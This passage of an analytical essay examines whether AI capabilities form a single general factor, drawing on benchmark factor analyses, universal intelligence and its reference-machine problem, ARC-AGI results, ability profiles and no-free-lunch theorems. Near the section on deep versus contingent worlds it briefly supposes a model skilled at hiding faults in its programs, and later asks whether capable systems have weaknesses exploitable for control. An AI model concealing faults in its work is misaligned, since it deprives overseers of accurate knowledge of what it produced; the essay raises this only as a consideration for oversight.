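Half the variance is much less than 75% or 90%. For a few dozen tests, it corresponds to an average correlation of just under 0.5, whereas a first component with 90% of the variance in five tests corresponds to about 0.88. The share is probably lower partly because Epoch AI used only benchmarks created since 2023, which leaves out many of the tests that the earliest and weakest models took. However, the analysis filled gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are, and may have raised the share.

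In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation compares only the order in which the benchmarks rank the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics, coding and reasoning were largely separate abilities in these models, we would expect a much larger difference between those two medians.

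### A general factor with specific ones

Even if a general factor is real, specific abilities can still explain some differences in performance. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible arrangements of factors, using the answers of more than 4,000 freely downloadable models to individual questions from six benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (higher is better) |
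|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last column gives the chance that the fitted model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors. A single general factor predicts nearly as well, at 0.90. Unrelated factors alone predict just as well as the preferred arrangement, but they don't explain the correlations between benchmarks. The arrangement with the smallest misfit predicts new answers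 badly, which suggests that it fits noise in the data.

Even the preferred arrangement doesn't show that each benchmark measures its own ability. Some of the more flexible arrangements still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Pairs of questions from different benchmarks also had similarities that none of the arrangements captured.

The general factor rose steadily with model size, while most of the specific factors hardly changed. The exception was a benchmark of general knowledge, on which larger models had an additional advantage. The factor specific to following instructions depended mainly on how developers had tuned their models after the initial training. Some of this tuning was associated with better instruction-following but worse results on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of "soft reasoning".

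Ranking the models by the general factor gave a similar order to the public leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. However, of the models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one was also in the top 1% on the general factor, though about 90% were in the top 10%. A single number can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two strong models is better.

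### Is the factor getting weaker?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tracks the correlations over time. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks. These were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

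The first component captured 90% of the variance on these five. The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The parallel analysis thresholds were 2.06 for the first eigenvalue and 1.48 for the second, so the analysis supported only one component.

Krakauer summarises such a list of eigenvalues by its *effective dimension*:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

d ranges from 1, when one eigenvalue accounts for all the variance, to K, when all K are equal. The five eigenvalues add up to 5.03 and their squares add up to 20.39, so d is 5.03²/20.39, or about 1.24 (Krakauer gives 1.23). The same formula gives about 2.0 for the six measures in Spearman's table. AI models therefore differed along fewer dimensions on these benchmarks than Spearman's schoolboys did on his measures.

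The effective dimension is not a count of abilities, because the formula also counts variance specific to one test, including measurement error. For example, four tests that all correlate at 0.5 fit a single general factor perfectly, but their eigenvalues of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a d of 16/7, or about 2.3.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark:

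| Period | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, in the first half of this history developers all used larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a long series of steps before they answer, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, with deep search for a solution at one end and broad recall at the other.

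The 64% figure comes from four models, which is far too few. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so even if their scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the second dimension is unconfirmed. Parallel analysis found no second component in any of the groups large enough to test.

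A better comparison is between the two middle periods, each with seven models scored on all five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, and the effective dimension rose from 1.19 to 1.62. Krakauer thinks the models really diverged, because a few months leaves little time for a general upward trend to affect the correlations.

But the models in the later group may have been closer together in general ability. Suppose general ability contributes a variance of 9 to scores on every benchmark, and factors specific to each benchmark contribute 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 9/10, and the first component of five benchmarks captures 92% of the variance. If the next group of models differs less in general ability, so that this variance is only 2.5 instead of 9, the correlation falls to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, and the first component captures 77%. The share has fallen as much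 as it did in the data, although the abilities are related exactly as before. Scores near the top of a benchmark have a similar effect, because little besides luck and errors in the questions separates the best models.

Krakauer also removed the first component, after which seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively and the average across all ten was −0.24. He reads this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. I don't think the average supports this. When the first component has nearly equal weights on five benchmarks, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The two clearly positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), are more informative.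 They look like small group factors of the kind psychologists find beneath *g*.

### What else could make benchmarks correlate?

Developers design AI models to do well on benchmarks and design each new model to improve on the last, whereas nobody designed the people in Spearman's studies to do well on his tests.

**Release dates** are the most obvious problem. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a table that covers many years will show strong correlations between almost any two benchmarks. Height and vocabulary correlate among children aged 5 to 15 for the same reason, since both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures. The time-horizon data, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

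To remove the effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations between the five main benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So release dates explain only part of the general factor.

**Size** also varies among models released at the same time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then let size influence the abilities and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for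 the limits at 0% and 100%. After these changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, it was the rescaling that broke up the dominant factor. With rescaled scores and no information about size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. Another of Kearns's calculations shows the effect of size more clearly. In the original scores, the largest eigenvalue was 11.70 out of 19, or 62%. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, it fell to 9.34, or 49%, and the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for a substantial part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

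Whether size is a confound is also debatable. If enlarging a network improves all its skills together, size is the kind of common cause that psychologists have looked for in the brain with little success. The dominant factor in Kearns's first analysis shared about 47% of its variance with model size, whereas *g* in people shares about 10% with white matter.

**Shared origins** make the evidence weaker than the number of models suggests. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more of it may do better on many benchmarks without having any general method of solving problems. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the public leaderboard are modified versions or mixtures of a few original models. A sample of four thousand such models therefore contains fewer than four thousand independent cases.

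**Developers also try to raise their scores on known benchmarks.** If a company works separately on programming, mathematics and general knowledge, its scores will rise on all three, and a company with less money or skill will fall behind on all three. Scores on the three will then correlate across companies even if progress on one doesn't improve the others.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability or fail to. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Models still improve at everything because customers want all of the abilities and developers can afford to supply them. We can't tell from the correlations which world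 we are in, just as we couldn't use them to distinguish Thomson's dice from a general ability.

AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict ordinary text from the web began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on tasks where a model acts on its own, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be odd if performance depended only on a general ability. But that training may improve other skills as well, so the spending could also fit a deep world.

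One test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and see whether it correlates with the general component. Outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to new benchmarks when the best models do badly on them, so well-known benchmarks may not be a fair sample.

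An experiment would be more decisive. A developer could take several copies of one model, train each in a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. In a deep world, training in programming should also improve a model's mathematics and its understanding of stories, while in a contingent world it should improve little besides programming. Psychologists can't do anything comparable with people, but AI developers can, and they probably already have a lot of relevant data.

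The evidence so far seems to fit a mixture of the deep and contingent worlds. In Hardy and colleagues' data, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, as we would expect in a deep world. Models tuned to follow instructions were much better at that skill but little or no better at others, as we would expect in a contingent world. This comparison is observational, though, and the people who tuned the models may have differed in other ways.

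The answer matters for both oversight and forecasting. In a deep world, developers could not make a model excellent at programming while keeping it poor at hiding faults in its programs. In a contingent world, they might manage this by not training it to hide faults, provided that its other training didn't teach it that skill anyway. Each improvement in a contingent world would also need its own data and computing power, so general progress would last only as long as developers kept paying for them.

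### Adding people to the scale

The general factor in these studies describes differences between AI models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to put people on the same scale, using nine human groups that range from average adults to committees of experts. A single dimension doesn't fit both people and models, because most people get nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles and do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. The researchers could fit one dimension only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

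Their alternative rates each model or human group on four abilities. Each benchmark weights the abilities differently, and the weighted sum determines the expected score, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and "legacy QA" (mainly older question-answering tests). This version was much better than a one-dimensional one at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

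The number four is not well established. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and they gave more weight to results in which each new release in a family of models improved on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the case for more than one dimension doesn't depend on any of this, because no single ordering can put people above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science questions.

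## Can one number measure the intelligence of any possible agent?

General factors describe how the members of a group differ, so they can't score an agent that belongs to no group. A formula can do this if it fixes the tasks and their weights in advance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known formula of this kind. (Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind.) They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a sum:

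Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In chess, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, and the total in any environment is at most 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest such program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1024.

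There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit because a bit has two possible values. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure on which expecting 10 raises an agent's score on average.

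*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The objection has some merit, because even if the razor is a good rule for choosing beliefs, it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count more toward intelligence than success in a complicated one. Simple environments also aren't always easier, since a very complicated environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

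IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure, because chess is only one environment and its rules take many bits to describe. A simple program that recorded which actions had led to reward, and mostly repeated them, would score higher. The highest scorer would be AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but suggest that we might not be far ahead of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for our own senses.

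Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a scale can rank agents even if none scores near the top.

### The choice of programming language

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist does perfectly in the first and fails in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three. The lengths of the shortest programs depend on the programming language, so the table gives weights for two languages.

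| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weight in language X (K = 1, 2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Weight in language Y (K = 3, 2, 1) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In language X, the specialist scores 0.50 and the generalist scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45. In language Y, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.60. The ranking flips although neither agent has changed. Any average of abilities depends on its weights in this way, and here the choice of language sets the weights.

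Computer scientists call the language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the *reference machine*. The choice of machine matters more for universal intelligence than for many other uses of complexity. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator of fixed length, say *c* bits. A few hundred extra bits make little difference to the complexity of a string that takes millions of bits to describe, but universal intelligence uses weights of 2^(−K), so an extra *c* bits can divide a weight by 2^*c*. In the example, K changes by at most 2 bits, and the specialist's score falls by a factor of 4. A translator of only 100 bits would allow weights to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

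Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved how large the effect can be. Suppose the first action in an environment determines whether an agent gets the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent that makes the wrong first choice there will score below 0.001, however well it does in every other environment.

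Leike and Hutter showed that even AIXI can score arbitrarily close to zero if the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. They did this by making AIXI's first move the losing action. Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the top. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

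They also prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that leads them to the point where they first diverge, then rewards one agent's choice forever and gives the other nothing. Any ranking of agents over all computable environments therefore depends on how the environments are weighted.

### The defenders' reply

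Defenders reply that these reference machines are contrived, and that natural ones should give similar rankings. Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among them to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) add that very powerful agents would do well under any reference machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. The agents in Leike and Hutter's proofs get no such training.

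But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between a proposed machine and an ordinary one, which someone would still have to choose. The machine they use to favour a particular behaviour can run ordinary programs with as few as ten extra bits. Describing that machine on an ordinary one takes about as many bits as describing the favoured behaviour, plus some overhead. The requirement would therefore exclude machines that favour an elaborate strategy, but probably not one that favours doing nothing.

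Legg and Veness offer some experimental evidence instead. No program can compute K for every environment, because confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever finish. They avoided this problem by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so an unweighted average of an agent's scores over the sample already gives simple environments more weight.

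They used a language with very few symbols, discarded programs that ran for too long, and tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that acted at random at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. The order changed little when they varied the number of symbols on the program's tape from 2 to 20. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and ranked lower in shorter runs, so the ranking depended on how long the agents had to learn.

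These results are encouraging, but they cover only small variations on one language. Legg and Veness themselves point out that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents that are good at logic.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of how well it performs. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for prior knowledge, experience, and how much the tasks differ from what the system has seen before. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at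 a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent.

Fast learners also score somewhat higher on universal intelligence, because an agent loses reward while it is learning. But Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out how efficiently an agent uses computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

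Chollet's definition still produces a single number by combining results across tasks, so somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights. He acknowledges this, and says even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

His benchmark, ARC-AGI, uses unfamiliar puzzles that require little specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of interactive games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%.

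Progress has been fast. ARC Prize runs an annual contest for systems that can work offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that the best contest score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%. The top system in an early trial of ARC-AGI-3 had scored 12.58% (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026).

OpenAI's models, which run outside the contest, have scored higher still. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. The model was connected to the test by ARC Prize's standard software, or *harness*, which let it keep notes. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9%, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, again with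 a special harness.

A score of 100% means roughly that the system used as few actions as a good human player. The result is impressive, and ARC-AGI-3 is no longer an example of something AI can't do. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AGI, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the advance seems genuine but denies that it proves general intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

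The test also departs from Chollet's definition, because it counts actions within each game but not the experience a system gained beforehand. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need fewer actions, and the formula would deduct nothing for the practice. Human players bring years of experience too, and nobody has a good way to express theirs and a model's in the same units. The 37-point difference between harnesses also shows that the score belongs to a model together with its software, so a ranking of models alone may depend on who wrote the software.

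Even a fair measure of efficiency at puzzles might not predict much else. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. People did not consistently prefer the models that did better on the puzzles.

### Levels, generality and profiles

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have worked on these problems since the 1990s. Their generality metric, unlike an average, distinguishes a system that fails only on the hardest tasks from one that fails on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluation requires it.

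However, the metric needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can change which agent counts as more general. Psychologists usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many people fail it, so the estimate depends on who takes the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts this method with using written criteria to fix the levels of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, wrote criteria of this kind for 18 scales, covering abilities, areas of knowledge, and features such as the length of a task. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and the researchers then estimated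 a profile for each of 15 models from how its success rate fell as the demands rose.

Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. The profiles predicted success on unfamiliar kinds of task better than methods that didn't use them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, which announced the work's publication in *Nature* in April 2026, says conflicting claims about whether AI can reason arise because tests demand very different levels of reasoning.

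The scales don't solve the problem of combining abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which uses a similar method, warns that level 4 on working memory is not equivalent in absolute terms to level 4 on understanding other minds.

Hernández-Orallo's latest test, in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), goes back to measuring difficulty by the length of programs. His original C-test, from 1998, asked people to continue letter series such as a, d, g, j. It measured the complexity of a series by the length of the program that produces it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. A computer can calculate this sum, unlike K. The new test replaces the simple computer that ran these programs with a language model, and the "programs" are now hints in ordinary English.

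Suppose the series is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. A useful hint would be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". If the reference model assigns this hint a probability of 1/1024 after seeing the series, the hint contributes 10 bits. If the model then generates 512 tokens (pieces of text) on the way to the right continuation, that adds log₂ 512 = 9 bits, for a total of 19. The difficulty of the series is the lowest total the search can find. Each additional bit doubles the expected amount of searching.

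Because the process starts with a rule and generates the series from it, a small model can certify questions that much stronger models usually can't answer. With the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 series passed all the checks. Twelve other models then tried them. Success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and on the hardest series, from about 190 to 380 bits, even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate below a third.

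Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with a different reference model, Phi-4, which is a small test of how much the reference machine matters. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which each model would solve about half the series. This is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's fitted success rate is two thirds and one third.

| Model | Reference: Qwen3-14B | Reference: Phi-4 |
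|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 141 | 152 |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 98 |

With Phi-4 as the reference, the three strong models stay well ahead of the three weaker ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead disappears and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overtakes Claude Haiku 4.5. The second analysis used only 38 series, so chance may explain some of the changes. Both references are language models trained on human text, so switching between them is a much milder change than the ones in Leike and Hutter's proofs.

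### Definition and discovery

Universal intelligence gives every agent one number because it is a weighted sum of the agent's scores across environments. It would do so even if success in one environment didn't predict success in any other, so the number's existence isn't evidence for the one-dimensional view. Legg and Veness did find, though, that the ranking of their agents mostly stayed the same when the details of the language changed, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

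Chollet's measure is also one-dimensional by definition. The ARC-AGI results show that AI systems have become much better at learning unfamiliar puzzles and games from little experience within the test. But the definition doesn't establish whether a system that learns games efficiently will also learn other skills efficiently.

Ability profiles start from the opposite assumption. They have 18 entries because the researchers wrote 18 scales, and they would still have 18 if one underlying ability determined them all. However, the study found that a larger network and more training in reasoning improve different entries, which is evidence against a single scale, at least for the 15 models studied.

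Hernández-Orallo's new test places every series on one scale of difficulty by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee that its results will agree with those of other tests. Among the ten models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.95, but the result is still modest evidence for a common dimension among language models. No people took the test, so it provides no evidence that humans belong on the same scale.

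## Does mathematics rule out general intelligence?

Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. If every possible problem counted equally, all agents would get the same average score. The *no-free-lunch theorems* establish roughly this, and people often cite them to argue that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a no-free-lunch theorem for learning. A learner sees the right answers for some inputs and has to guess the answers for the others. Its error is the share of those guesses that are wrong, so remembering the answers it has seen doesn't lower its error. If we average over every possible function from inputs to answers, with equal weight on each, all learners have the same expected error.

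The smallest case has two inputs and two possible answers, 0 and 1, which makes four functions. The learner sees the answer for the first input and guesses the second. It can follow one of four rules:

| True answers (first, second) | Guess the same as the first | Guess the opposite | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
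| 1, 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule is right for exactly two of the four functions. Whatever the first answer is, two functions are still possible, and they disagree about the second answer, so any guess is right for exactly one of them.

More data doesn't help a predictor on average when all possible histories count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 ways to predict each day's breakfast from the days before. Each way makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

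*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar result for search. Suppose a program is looking for the lowest point in a landscape and can check the height of one new place at a time. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a program that heads downhill finds low ground no faster than one that heads uphill. In most of these landscapes, the heights of neighbouring places are unrelated, so a slope doesn't help predict the heights beyond it.

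### Coin tosses and real problems

Giving every function equal weight is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide the answer for each input, so the answers a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the uniform average can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. The theorems also don't favour specialists, since a specialist's average performance over all functions is the same as a generalist's.

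The standard reply is that in real problems, some functions are more likely than others. Suppose that in the table above, the two functions with matching answers each turn up 40% of the time and the other two 10% each. Guessing that the second answer matches the first is then right 80% of the time, guessing that it differs is right 20% of the time, and the other two rules are right 50% of the time.

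In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real data have this kind of structure. At most about two strings in 10³⁰ can be described in 100 fewer bits than they contain. But the researchers substantially compressed the labels in most of their real data sets, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertisement clicks as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks still generalised well to new cases, so quite different problems seem to share some structure that one method can use.

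Wolpert doesn't think this reply settles the matter. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he points out that the theorems don't imply that real problems are uniformly distributed, and that we can't choose a method just by knowing that they aren't. If the 40% and 10% in the example were swapped, guessing the opposite would be the best rule. He also shows that all methods again perform equally well if we average over every possible distribution of problems. *Cross-validation*, for instance, means choosing the method that does best on data held back for testing. Without some assumption about the world, nobody can prove that this is better than choosing the method that does worst.

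*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some learners beat others on average if simple problems get more weight. Wolpert accepts such results but says they just assume a particular distribution. He is right that this is an assumption, and as we saw with universal intelligence, what counts as simple depends on the programming language. But scientists make much the same assumption whenever they expect the next experiment to resemble earlier ones, so a general intelligence that relied on it would be no worse off than science.

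Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the locations in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. If all three are equally likely, every order of opening them takes two tries on average. If the prize is never in the third box, opening that box last takes 1.5 tries on average, and opening it first takes 2.5. They argue that classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

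Every learner still relies on assumptions about the world, and will do badly where they are false. But one learner could be good at nearly everything people care about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard learning methods take their assumptions as an input, along with the data. Such a method can be general, even though each use of it depends on a particular assumption.

The theorems also imply that a learner which beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others, but those might be functions that nobody will ever encounter. They therefore don't show that a very capable AI system must have a weakness that matters for control. An overseer would need other evidence of such a weakness.

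### "General" and "universal"

No-free-lunch reasoning was part of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun thinks human generality is an illusion because people judge it by the problems they can think of. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," but that there are many we can't imagine.

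Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports, he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. His claim was about what a brain could learn with unlimited time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. To Hassabis, the remarkable thing was that humans had invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

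LeCun is clearly right about the number of problems. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible black-and-white pictures on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Writing down a rule that sorts them into two groups at random would take one bit per picture, enough to fill more than two million one-terabyte drives. No brain could learn most such rules, and neither could a computer with less memory than that. This limit applies to every physical system, so it can't show that humans are *unusually* specialised.

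Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem: it is too easy to meet. A cheap laptop could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. The interesting question is how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has, and both men's positions allow that it could be a great deal.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues developed LeCun's side of the argument in February 2026. They repeat the point about blind spots and give echolocation as an example of a skill humans lack. But people understand echolocation well enough to have built sonar, so lacking a skill doesn't always make a problem unimaginable or unsolvable.

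They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards, since ordinary computers can easily beat him. This shows that humans can be far from the highest possible level at a task, but not that their abilities are narrow, because a person who is mediocre at a thousand things still has broad abilities.

The argument from finite resources is more serious. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them.

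How well a generalist can compete with a specialist depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose two developers each have 100 units to spend, and a unit spent on one task raises the system's level at that task by 1. With ten tasks that share nothing, a specialist reaches level 100 at its task, while a generalist whose units are divided evenly reaches 10 at each. Now suppose that a unit spent on shared skills raises the level at every task by 0.6. The generalist can then reach 60 at all ten tasks, and could do the same with a thousand. The specialist is still ahead at its own task, but a generalist with 200 units would reach 120 and overtake it. General systems may well have larger budgets, because their developers can sell them to customers with many different needs.

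Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They warn that it can also do harm when tasks compete for space in a network or pull its parameters in different directions, a problem called *negative transfer*. They see a parallel in evolution, where adapting an organism to one environment often makes it worse in others.

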